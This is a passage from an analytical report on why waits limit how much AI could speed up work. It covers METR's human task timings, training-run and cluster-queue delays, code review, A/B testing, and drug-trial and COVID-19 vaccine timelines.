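| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

A score of 1.0 means the maintainers could accept the work as it was, and 0.25 means it needed minor changes first. The contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the maintainers. Kwa and colleagues attribute the difference to context, the knowledge of a project that its regular staff have and outsiders lack. Contractors had to find out what the project's tools were or remind themselves how a statistical method worked.

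This extra time is active work, so the comparison is not evidence about waiting time. An outsider who thought ten times faster could learn the code sooner but would still have to wait as long for a reviewer to answer. The sample is also very small, and one of the four contractor attempts was on a slightly different version of the job.

AI agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Issue 11 required adding simple comments to ten files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes, but three AI models failed at it in about 30 attempts. METR therefore advises people to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need a few minutes.

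In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects more broadly to the human timings, calling the tasks contrived and the contractors a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR agrees that the choice of people matters and that the best engineers would be faster. It replies that random errors in the human times barely affect the long-run trend, because the tasks range from seconds to many hours. That reply is a good defence of the trend, but a weaker defence of any claim that a particular AI can do, say, 12 hours of work.

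### How "time *t*" became 167 hours

Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* describes human experts as "given time *t*" but doesn't say whether nights, weekends or waiting count. Tasks that take a second or an hour don't need such a rule, but Ngo's one-day examples already include negotiating business deals and running scientific experiments, which depend on how quickly another company replies or an instrument works.

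Kwa and colleagues describe Ngo's month as 167 work hours, but they added the restriction to working hours. In the discussion below Ngo's post, a reply that appears to be Ngo's counts a day as 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours), which is closer to an eight-hour working day than to 24 hours. But its writer calls the forecast "very haphazard" and uses only powers of ten, so the reply is weak evidence of what Ngo meant.

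Kwa and colleagues also chose a month because new employees start to complete their training and become productive at around that point, which is a reason based on calendar time. Converting the month to 167 hours works well for a full-time job, because an employee who has to wait for one project can work on another. It does not work for a single project with long waits, such as the hospital program.

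Two tasks of equal length can also differ greatly in difficulty. A commenter on Ngo's post wrote that summarising a 10,000-page book and doing original research on a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month, but expected AI to manage the summary far sooner. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together in time than most people would think.

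METR's January 2026 definition, the serial human labour that an AI can replace, fits the working-hours reading. "Serial" excludes work that is easy to divide. METR would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its standard example of a long task is fixing a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault. An hour that a contractor spends watching a program run is not labour in the usual sense, but the timings may still include it.

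### Tasks too long to time

Most of METR's long tasks have no measured human time. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and raised the number rated at eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It had timed people successfully on only five of those 31. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that for HCAST tasks nobody completed, the published time is a forecast by the task's creator. Anyone who estimates that a task takes two days must decide, perhaps without noticing, whether to count the hours when a program is running.

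Estimates can be far off even for short tasks. Kwa and colleagues asked contractors to fix four software problems that annotators for another benchmark had estimated would take under 15 minutes. The fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The annotators had assumed an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code, but the contractors had none. Two tasks estimated at one to four hours did take between two and three hours.

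Contractors also fail most often on long tasks. Kwa and colleagues applied their method for calculating AI time horizons to the contractors and got about an hour and a half. They consider this artificially low because METR, which paid people for up to eight hours, also gave them reasons to quit early. Still, success rates on longer tasks were often below 50 percent, so the recorded times describe the people who found the task manageable.

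Having too few hard tasks also makes the results imprecise. To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the AI fails as well as tasks that it completes. Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks, and Lee reports that METR put its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The notice that figures above 16 hours were unreliable came a few months later, in May 2026. That limit is about a tenth of a 167-hour working month.

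Errors in the human times can bias horizon estimates as well as make them less precise. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for these errors might lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30 percent, though it couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent. A 30 percent reduction would lower a 12-hour horizon to a little over eight hours.

Equal ratios of time don't always represent equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Among tasks that took people between two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

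METR updated its results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks include some with estimated human times far longer than any in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. AI models continued to improve exponentially on some abilities but remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

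Using longer tasks will not be enough to establish what a horizon of months or years means. In January 2026, METR asked whether an AI with a three-year horizon that replaced a person on a three-year project could do the job completely independently, or would need as much feedback from a manager as that person did. It concluded that there was no right answer, because none of its tasks involved back-and-forth with a human.

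## Waits for runs, queues, code review and user tests in software projects

METR's timings leave out most waiting, so evidence about it has to come from records of real projects. The most detailed are the logs of computer clusters, where scheduling software records when users submit each job and when it starts and ends. Companies keep similar logs of code review. These logs show how long a job took but not whether its owner waited for it or worked on something else, so the logged times are upper limits on the time people lost.

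### Training runs

The longest runs are those that train leading models. According to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, OpenAI's GPT-3 took 15 days to train in 2020. GPT-4 took 95 days, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 89, and xAI's Grok 3 took 90. Training time depends on the number of chips as well as the amount of computation. Falcon-180B used a tenth of the computation of Llama 3.1-405B but took 180 days, twice as long. The newest run on Epoch AI's list dates from July 2025, so the list does not cover the leading models of 2026.

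Among 38 leading language models released after 2020, training time grew about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI nevertheless estimates that a run longer than about nine months is a poor use of money, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Suppose the developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and a run keeps the chips and algorithms it started with. If progress multiplies the value of a day's training by *e<sup>g</sup>* each year, a run of *T* years achieves an amount proportional to

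*T* × *e*<sup>−*gT*</sup>,

which is highest when *T* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI puts progress in algorithms at threefold a year and progress in chips at 1.35-fold. Then *g* is the natural logarithm of 3 × 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

The length of a run is therefore partly a choice, and faster researchers would choose shorter runs. If AI workers raised progress in algorithms from threefold to ninefold a year, the best length would fall to under five months. But the assumption that a run keeps its original algorithms is too strict. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that engineers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, keep adding algorithmic changes and faster code during pretraining runs that last months. A developer who can do this loses less by starting a run before better algorithms are available.

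*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the team's largest reasoning model, on a cluster with 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Pretraining and two short follow-up stages took 47 days, including restarts after crashes. The team used only half the chips for the first 9.5 days. If twice the chips would have doubled the speed, using all of them from the start would have saved almost five days. Post-training took the other nine of the 56 days, and the team ran each of its stages several times with different settings. The 56 days do not include the research that produced the recipe.

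Final training runs also use only part of a developer's compute. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* draws on the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and finds that most of their R&D compute spending goes to other work, such as experiments.

Ordinary research projects can also need weeks of computing time. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) needed roughly 15 days on a workstation with four GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI training), though some single runs were much shorter, such as a fine-tuning run on a small model that took about an hour and a half. The main experiments for *DRILL* (2026), a project on training robots, took about four weeks on 24 GPUs, with some phases running in parallel.

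Money can shorten such runs a great deal. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) compares machines that a university group might buy to train a language model with a billion parameters. Training would take 30 days on a $40,000 machine, eight or nine on a $130,000 machine, and four on a $250,000 machine. The gains shrink as the number of chips grows. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) reports a standard fine-tuning test on a new Japanese cluster. The test took 28 minutes on eight GPUs, 4.8 minutes on 64 and 1.3 minutes on 768, so it ran more than 20 times as fast with 96 times as many chips. In a larger test, doubling the chips from 256 to 512 raised the share of time they spent exchanging data from 16 to 19 percent.

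Buying a service instead of hardware can replace a wait for machines with a wait set by the provider's rules. The *Safety Mid-Training* team needed three to five days per model size to generate training data on its own GPUs. Using a commercial model over the internet took one to two days, limited by how many requests the provider accepted.

### Queues for shared computers

A run often has to wait to start because other people are using the chips. Four sets of logs show how much the wait varies. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) covers Philly, a service on which Microsoft's product groups trained models. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers Acme, where the Shanghai AI Laboratory developed language models on 4,704 GPUs. For *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026),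 Sheinberg, Gupta and Li monitored a university cluster of 319 GPUs. The fourth set comes from Konishi and colleagues' cluster of 800 GPUs, which served a single project, a Japanese medical language model.

| Cluster and period | Jobs | Time in the queue | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philly, October–December 2017 | 96,260 | In one large group, at least 10 minutes for 10% of one-GPU jobs and 25% of jobs on more than four GPUs | About 0.5% over a week |
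| Acme, March–August 2023 | 1.09 million | Longest for small evaluation jobs | Median 2 minutes; under 5% over a day |
| University cluster, ten days in autumn 2024 | 7,399 | Median nearly 2 hours for one GPU, 2 days for several | Median about 2 hours; a quarter over 8 hours |
| Japanese cluster, December 2024–March 2025 | One project's jobs | No other projects to wait for | Mostly tens of minutes; 13.6% of jobs on 17–32 machines over a week |

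A typical one-GPU job on the university cluster thus waited about as long as it ran. On all four clusters, most jobs were short and a few ran for days or weeks. A researcher who runs many small tests a day may spend more time waiting in the queue than waiting for the tests to run, while someone training a large model waits far longer for the run to finish than for it to start.

The queues were partly due to inefficient scheduling. On the university cluster, jobs used only 29 percent of the GPUs' computing capacity on average, because the scheduler reserved whole GPUs for each job even when the job barely used them. Users also had to request a running time in advance, and only about a fifth of the requests were within a factor of two of the actual time, so the scheduler could not plan well. Sheinberg and colleagues recommend predicting running times from past jobs and letting several jobs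 share a GPU. These software changes could shorten the queues without new hardware.

At Microsoft, fragmentation caused about 80 percent of the time that multi-GPU jobs spent waiting, because the free GPUs were scattered across many machines. The scheduler could start a job sooner by accepting scattered GPUs, but the job could then take longer to run because the GPUs had to exchange data over a slower network. Jobs on 16 GPUs used 44 percent of the GPUs' capacity when they ran on two machines and 29 percent when they ran on eight.

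At the Shanghai laboratory, the quick jobs that tested a model's abilities waited longest in the queue, because the laboratory reserved most of its chips for pretraining and these jobs had to share the rest. On one of its two clusters, evaluation jobs made up 93 percent of all jobs but used only 0.8 percent of the GPU time. Giving them priority would have slowed the large runs very little, and the developers would have learned sooner whether a model was improving.

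The laboratory's engineers also found that an evaluation job used its GPU only about half the time. In one coding test, loading the model and preparing the data took 30 percent of the job's time, and checking the finished programs took another 19 percent. The engineers moved such steps off the GPUs and spread the work more evenly, which let them complete a batch of evaluations up to 1.8 times as fast.

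A project with its own cluster, like the one in Japan, does not have to queue behind outside users. Its members can still compete with one another for chips, and they still have to wait for week-long runs to finish.

### Runs that fail

Many hours of running time produce no finished model. At Microsoft, the 31 percent of jobs that failed or that users stopped used about 55 percent of the GPU time. In Shanghai, about 40 percent of jobs failed, and completed jobs used only 20 to 30 percent of the GPU resources.

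However, stopping a job is often sensible. In the Japanese project, cancelled jobs used 73.5 percent of the GPU time and failed jobs only 0.3 percent. The developers set a generous maximum length for each run, watched its progress, and ended it when the model had stopped improving. Jeon and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's users could have done this more. About three quarters of the successful jobs for which they had data came within 0.1 percent of their best result after 40 percent of the planned training. The remaining training improved the result very little, though that difference could matter if the experiment was meant to achieve it.

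Programming mistakes usually stop a job early. Of the Microsoft jobs that failed because of unreadable input, half failed within two minutes. If such a job has spent two days in a queue, the mistake has wasted those two days. Jeon and colleagues recommend trying each job on a single GPU first, which would catch simple errors before the job joins the main queue. A careful AI programmer could also avoid some of these errors, so better programming can reduce this waiting.

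Hardware faults are rarer but affect the longest runs. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analysed 11 months of data on four million jobs from two clusters at Meta. On the larger cluster, hardware faults hit 0.2 percent of jobs, but those jobs accounted for about 19 percent of the GPU running time. A fault in one chip can stop a job running on thousands, so the average time between failures falls as a job uses more chips. Kokolis and colleagues project an average of 1.8 hours between failures for a job on 16,384 GPUs.

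To limit the damage, developers regularly save a copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint, from which training can resume. Let *M* be the average time between failures, *u* the time a restart takes, *c* the time it takes to save a checkpoint, and *d* the time between checkpoints. For a long run that does not have to queue, Kokolis and colleagues estimate the share of elapsed time in which the model makes progress as

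(1 − (*u* + *d*/2)/*M*) / (1 + *c*/*d*).

After each failure, the run has to restart and repeat the work done since the last checkpoint, which averages half the interval between checkpoints. Saving more often reduces the repeated work, but each save takes time. The best interval is approximately √(2*cM*), where *c* is the time needed to save a checkpoint and *M* is the average time between failures.

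With 1.8 hours between failures and five minutes each for a restart and a checkpoint, the best interval between checkpoints is about 33 minutes, and training makes progress 70 percent of the time. A run that needs 60 days of uninterrupted training would take 86 days. If engineers cut the time to save a checkpoint to 30 seconds, the best interval would be ten minutes, training would make progress 86 percent of the time, and the run would take 69 days. Such a speedup is realistic, since the Shanghai engineers made checkpointing between 3.6 and 58.7 times as fast. Better engineering could remove 17 of the 26 days lost in this example, but the 60 days of training would remain.

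People's working hours add to these delays. Developers in Shanghai at first restarted failed runs by hand and took turns on call, including at night. After network errors, the median restart took about seven minutes, but a few took so long that the average was almost ten hours. The laboratory later automated much of the diagnosis and recovery. An AI that watched a run around the clock would bring a similar benefit even if it thought no faster than an engineer. But it could not replace a broken part, and three of the 21 faults in the Japanese project required new hardware that took days or weeks to arrive.

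Even a healthy cluster needs time to start a large job. *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 28,000 training jobs at ByteDance in one week. Jobs on more than 100 GPUs typically took six or seven minutes to start, and some took 15 or more. These delays add up because engineers restart jobs often. One job on 4,864 GPUs had 26 full start-ups in 21 hours, ten of them for debugging. At six or seven minutes each, the 26 start-ups would have taken almost three hours. In tests on up to 128 GPUs, new software halved the start-up delay by fetching the most important files first and not reinstalling the same programs every time.

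### Automated tests and code review

A change to a company's software usually has to pass automated tests and a colleague's review before it takes effect. Large companies have so much code that the tests form a queue. *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao et al., 2017) explains that Google could not test every change individually, despite its enormous computing resources, so engineers waited longer for results.

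One way to reduce waiting is to run fewer tests. *Predictive Test Selection* (Machalica, Samylkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a system at Facebook that learned from past results which tests a given change was likely to fail. It halved the computing cost of testing and still caught more than 99.9 percent of faulty changes. The paper measures cost rather than delay, but running fewer tests should also shorten the queue. More machines would help too, except where a single test is slow or one test needs the result of another.

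The wait for code review depends on people's schedules. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) studied nine million changes at Google and found that the median review took under four hours from start to finish. Earlier studies at Microsoft found medians between about 15 and 24 hours. At Google, small changes typically got a first response within an hour, and very large ones after about five hours. Reading the code takes up little of this time, since Google's engineers spent about three hours a week reviewing other people's changes.

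The difference matters most when each change depends on the approval of the last. Thirty reviews in a row would take 120 hours at four hours each, but 720 hours, or a month, at 24 hours each. Engineers avoid much of this waiting by starting the next change before the reviewer replies, at the risk of having to redo it.

Reminders shorten code review only a little. They can draw attention to a forgotten change, but they do not give a busy reviewer more time. *Using Nudges to Accelerate Code Reviews at Scale* (Shan, Sukhdeo and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial with more than 30,000 engineers at Meta. When a change had gone 24 hours without activity, a program reminded the reviewers most likely to respond. The time until a reviewer first acted fell by 9.9 percent and total review time fell by 6.8 percent, with no sign that reviewers had become less careful. At that rate, a 24-hour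 review would be about an hour and a half shorter.

AI could lengthen these queues by producing more code for the same reviewers. The best research so far covers GitHub Copilot, which originally suggested code as people typed, and open-source projects, where much of the work is voluntary. In *AI-Assisted Programming May Decrease the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) found that experienced project members reviewed 6.5 percent more code after Copilot's introduction, while their own output of new code fell by 19 percent. Most of the additional code came from less experienced contributors and needed more rework. Song, Agarwal and Wen found in *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* that Copilot raised projects' code contributions by 5.9 percent and the time needed to coordinate and merge them by 8 percent.

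Both results suggest longer queues, but the effects are modest and come from an early kind of tool. Agents that write whole programs can produce far more code per person, and reviewers may also use AI to read it. These studies can't show whether the extra code would lengthen queues more than AI-assisted review would shorten them. A company could eliminate most of the wait by letting software approve low-risk changes. If it still requires a person to understand every change, the wait can't be shorter than the time that person needs to read it.

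### Tests with customers

A change that passes review may still fail with customers. Many companies therefore run A/B tests, which randomly show some visitors the old version and others the new one. Even when the new version takes a minute to build, the test often takes a week or more.

One reason is sample size. Customers differ so much that a small improvement is hard to distinguish from chance. For a yes-or-no outcome such as buying something, each group needs about

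*n* = 16 × *p*(1 − *p*)/*δ*²

visitors, where *p* is the usual share who buy and *δ* is the smallest change in that share the company wants to detect. The 16 comes from two conventional choices: a 5 percent risk of seeing an effect where there is none, and an 80 percent chance of detecting one that exists.

Suppose 5 percent of visitors to a shop's website buy something, and the shop wants to know whether a new page raises this to 5.25 percent. Then *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.0475 and *δ* is 0.0025, so each group needs 121,600 people and the test needs 243,200. With 20,000 new visitors a day, the test takes a little over 12 days. With 2,000 a day, it would take about four months. Because *δ* is squared, detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many people.

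The second reason is that people who shop on Monday mornings may differ from those who shop on Saturdays, so companies usually run tests for whole weeks. The shop would round its 12 days up to 14. A site with 200,000 visitors a day would have enough people after 30 hours, but its result would describe only one or two particular days. Large companies may therefore need to run a test for at least a week even when they have plenty of visitors.

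Some effects also appear late. Customers may click on a button because it is new, or take weeks to tire of a more intrusive advertisement. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-Term*, studied how people who see poor advertisements on Google gradually learn to ignore advertisements in general, an effect that a short test would miss. Their long experiments led Google to halve the number of advertisements in its mobile search results.

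Hohnhold and colleagues also used their long experiments to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements, so later tests of similar changes could be shorter. The model depended on those long experiments, however, and a very different product might change behaviour in ways it cannot predict.

Better statistics can also reduce the number of visitors a test needs. If the shop knows how much its visitors bought before the test, it can adjust for some of the differences between them that the new page didn't cause. Halving the variance this way would halve the sample, and the shop could finish in one week instead of two. It could also stop early if the new page did much better or worse than expected, provided it used a statistical method designed for repeated checks. Someone who checks an ordinary test every day and stops at the first positive result will often mistake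 chance for an improvement.

Large companies already run many tests at once on the same visitors, which works if the changes do not affect one another. However, faster AI workers cannot bring a shop more visitors, and tests that build on one another still take a week or two each.

### Chips and data centres

More hardware would shorten many waits for training runs and in queues, but getting it can take longer than any of those waits. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long developers have to wait for more computing power.

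| How the developer gets more computing | Total spending on computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
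| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A small team can remove its queue within days by renting chips, while a leading developer that wants ten times as much computing may have to build the capacity first. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time, though it considers four months plausible.

Part of the delay is physical, because workers have to put up buildings and the most advanced chipmaking machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Institutions add other delays. Environmental reviews for US federal decisions took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, although Epoch AI expects them to matter less under current policy, and a company can apply for permits before it has the money to build. Investors also add a delay when they wait to see how one large project pays off before funding the next.

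xAI built Colossus, a data centre with more than 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years. xAI needed Colossus to train Grok 3, so construction and the 90-day training run would have taken seven months in sequence. Colossus shows that a company willing to pay can avoid much of the normal lead time, but it is one exceptional case, and larger projects may depend on new power plants or chip factories.

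Lead times also matter less to a company that orders ahead. If it orders chips every month, chips arrive every month, even though each order takes half a year. This helps explain how supply can grow quickly despite long waits. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Ordering ahead works only for needs that the company foresees. If AI workers suddenly made its researchers ten times as productive, and the researchers wanted to run ten times as many experiments, the company would have to rent chips or make do with those it had already ordered.

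## Waits in laboratories, clinical trials and regulatory review, and cases where they were cut

Medical research has longer waits than software, and money shortens fewer of them. A company can rent more chips to finish a training run sooner, but it can't make a lung disease progress faster to find out whether a drug slows it. Drug developers announce the dates of their main steps, so we can compare the time spent designing a drug with the time spent testing it.

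### One drug's calendar

Rentosertib is an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills half of patients within about two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) reports that it took roughly 18 months to get from the target protein to a preclinical candidate, the molecule a company picks for formal safety testing. The later dates come from Insilico Medicine's *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug* and from the schedule reported in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026).

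| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target and designing the molecule | August 2019 – February 2021 | 18 |
| Animal studies and first tests in people | February 2021 – April 2023 | 26 |
| Phase 2a trial with 71 patients | April 2023 – August 2024 | 16 |
| Analysis and preparation for phase 3 | August 2024 – September 2026 | 25 |
| Phase 3: enrolling 320 patients | September 2026 – November 2028 | 26 |
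| Phase 3: treating the last patients, first results | November 2028 – December 2029 | 13 |
| Preparing the application | December 2029 – March 2030 | 3 |
| Regulator's review | March – September 2030 | 6 |
| Total | | 133 |

Everything after September 2026 is a plan. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first phase 3 patient on 9 September, and the trial's lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start if conditions are favourable. The August 2019 date comes from counting back 18 months from when the candidate was chosen. The company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, recalls identifying the target at the end of 2019, which would make the design stage about four months shorter.

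If the plan holds, developing rentosertib will take 11 years, and the AI-assisted design will account for 14 percent of that time. Zhavoronkov told reporters that AI speeds up the work until there is a drug candidate, and that afterwards "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

Much of the remaining time goes into finding patients. Each person in the phase 2a trial took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, but the trial lasted 16 months because patients joined gradually. Its 21 hospitals each enrolled about one patient every four months. The phase 3 plan, with about 50 hospitals, is based on almost the same rate per hospital. Using 100 hospitals might save 13 months if the extra ones recruited as quickly, though each would need a contract, trained staff and its own approvals. The last patient would still have to take the drug for 52 weeks.

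### What sets the length of each step

Some laboratory waits depend on how fast living things grow. Many human cell lines divide about once a day. Researchers often grow a genetically altered line from a single altered cell, which needs 20 doublings, or about 20 days, to become a million cells. A laboratory that already has the line in its freezer can skip most of this wait. A mouse pregnancy lasts about three weeks and the young need at least six more weeks to mature, so combining several genetic changes in one animal takes many months. The biologist Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that some disease experiments give no useful result until the mice have aged.

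Other waits are physical, but regulators set their length. For a drug that people will take for years, international guidelines generally call for six months of dosing in rodents and nine in another species. The animals have to live through those months, but regulators could accept a shorter test if it predicted harm equally well. Companies usually run the longest animal studies alongside early human trials, so the studies are less likely to delay the drug.

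Researchers also wait for institutions to provide funding, permissions and contracts. Blekhman estimates that grant money arrives 12 to 18 months after the application, and says that ethics approvals, animal-research approvals and agreements to share data or materials each take many months. Official time limits for review are shorter. A company can start a first human trial 30 days after applying to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unless the agency objects. Under the UK's 2004 trial rules, an ethics committee had 60 days to give its opinion. Much of the delay probably occurs outside these limits, while researchers prepare the application, answer questions or wait for two universities' lawyers to agree.

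Human trials usually have three phases. Phase 1 tests safety, often in healthy volunteers. Phase 2 looks for the right dose and early signs that the drug helps patients. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives typical lengths for drugs that reached approval between 2011 and 2020. The table combines these lengths with the laboratory figures.

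| Step | Typical length | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | Days to weeks | Physical: cell division |
| Breeding and ageing mice | Many months | Physical: pregnancy, growth, ageing |
| Long animal safety studies | 6–9 months of dosing | Physical, for a period that guidelines fix |
| Grant application | 12–18 months | Institutional: committees and competition |
| Ethics approval and contracts | Weeks to many months | Institutional: committee dates, lawyers |
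| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | Mixed: one dose group after another, set-up |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | Mixed: recruitment, treatment |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | Mixed: recruitment, follow-up, event counts |
| Regulatory process | 1.3 years | Institutional: reviewers' time, company's answers |

The four stages from phase 1 onwards add up to 10.5 years. *Trained Immunity* puts the whole route, including the laboratory work, at 10 to 15 years, so rentosertib's planned 11 years is at the fast end.

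How long a trial lasts depends heavily on the disease. *Pipeline progress and portfolio management of the top 30 pharma companies* found that trials of drugs for cancer and immune disorders lasted 3.9 years on average, compared with 1.1 years for drugs for the eyes and ears. This is probably partly because a cancer trial often continues until a set number of patients have died or become worse. Researchers can reach that number sooner by enrolling more people, but they can't choose when those deaths or declines happen.

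### Reviews before and after the user-fee law

Regulatory review is the easiest of these waits to study because the FDA records when each application arrives and when it approves the drug. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) covers all 1,355 new products approved from 1980 to 2022. The median time from first application to approval was 26.6 months before the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 and 9.9 months after a further law in 2012. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency doctors, reports that the median had already fallen from 29 months in 1987 to 17 months within two years of the 1992 law.

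The 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing their applications, and in return the agency accepted goals for how fast it would decide. The FDA now aims to decide on 90 percent of standard applications for new drugs within 10 months of the filing date, which is 60 days after submission, or about a year in all. For priority applications, which cover drugs that may significantly improve the treatment of serious conditions, the goal is six months from the filing date, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists. In the 2025 financial year, the FDA was meeting both goals for every new drug it had acted on.

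Deadlines alone would probably have achieved much less. A 1962 law already required the FDA to act within 180 days of filing, and the agency routinely took far longer. The fees paid for more reviewers, and extra capacity can greatly shorten an overloaded queue. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the extra reviewers, or rule out other causes. The mix of drugs also changed, with the share that used at least one special designation or faster pathway rising from 49 to 74 percent. But review times fell so quickly after 1992 that the law passed that year probably caused most of the drop.

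In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers that would cut the review of selected drugs from 10–12 months to one or two. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* dates the first vouchers to 16 October 2025 and the first approval to 9 December. The fast reviews are hard to generalise from because the agency picks the drugs. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, found that 10 of the first 22 drugs came from companies that had made pricing deals with the White House (CSPI, 2026). BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* describes one clear success, a pair of drugs for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. The pair had cut deaths by 54 percent in a phase 3 trial, and reviewers can decide quickly when the evidence is that strong.

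Even if every drug got a two-month review, the 10 months saved would shorten a 10.5-year clinical route by only 8 percent.

### COVID-19 vaccines

Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the design of their COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The FDA authorised the vaccine 11 months later.

| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
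| Designing the vaccine | 11–13 January | 2 |
| Making and checking the first batch, permission to test it | 13 January – 16 March | 63 |
| First volunteer to start of phase 3 | 16 March – 27 July | 133 |
| Phase 3 until the main result | 27 July – 30 November | 126 |
| FDA review and emergency authorisation | 30 November – 18 December | 18 |
| Total | | 342 |

Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved two of the 342 days. The big time savings came from overlapping steps that companies normally take one after another. Phase 2 began in May while researchers were still following the phase 1 volunteers, and phase 3 began before phase 2 had finished. Companies usually avoid this because they could spend heavily on a large trial or a factory for a vaccine that fails. Governments took over much of that risk. In August 2020 the US government ordered 100 million doses from Moderna for $1.5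 billion, three months before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked.

Regulators in the UK and the European Union also used rolling review, reading the data as it arrived instead of waiting for a complete application. The UK authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, nine days before the FDA, which held a public meeting of outside advisers before deciding. The American authorisations that month were for emergency use, and Moderna did not get a full licence until January 2022.

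The trials still took months. Moderna's volunteers received two doses four weeks apart, and the main analysis counted only illnesses that began at least two weeks after the second dose, so no illness could count until six weeks after a volunteer's first dose. The FDA also wanted half the volunteers to have at least two months of follow-up after their last dose, in case side effects appeared late.

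Moderna then had to wait for enough people to fall ill. Suppose each of two groups has *n* people, a share *r* of unvaccinated people fall ill each month, and the vaccine prevents a share *E* of illnesses. The placebo group produces *nr* cases a month and the vaccine group *nr*(1 − *E*), so the number of months until the trial has *D* cases is

*t* = *D* / [*nr*(2 − *E*)].

Moderna planned to count 151 cases in a trial with about 15,000 people in each group. If 0.5 percent of unvaccinated people fell ill each month and the vaccine prevented 90 percent of cases, reaching that number would take 1.8 months. With a tenth as many infections in the country, it would take 18 months. Infections surged in the autumn, and Moderna had 95 cases at its first analysis on 16 November and 196 two weeks later, of which 185 were in the placebo group. A larger trial could make up for a milder epidemic, at a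 higher cost, but could not shorten the six weeks between a participant's first dose and the point when cases began to count.

Amodei argues that even this was too slow and that regulators should arguably have approved the mRNA vaccines in about two months. That is hard to reconcile with how the trial worked if the two months are counted from the design. Moderna finished its first batch for human use on 7 February, 25 days after settling the design. With six weeks of dosing, the first volunteer could not have counted towards the result until day 67. Approval in two months would have required a different kind of evidence, such as antibody levels or results from deliberately infected volunteers.

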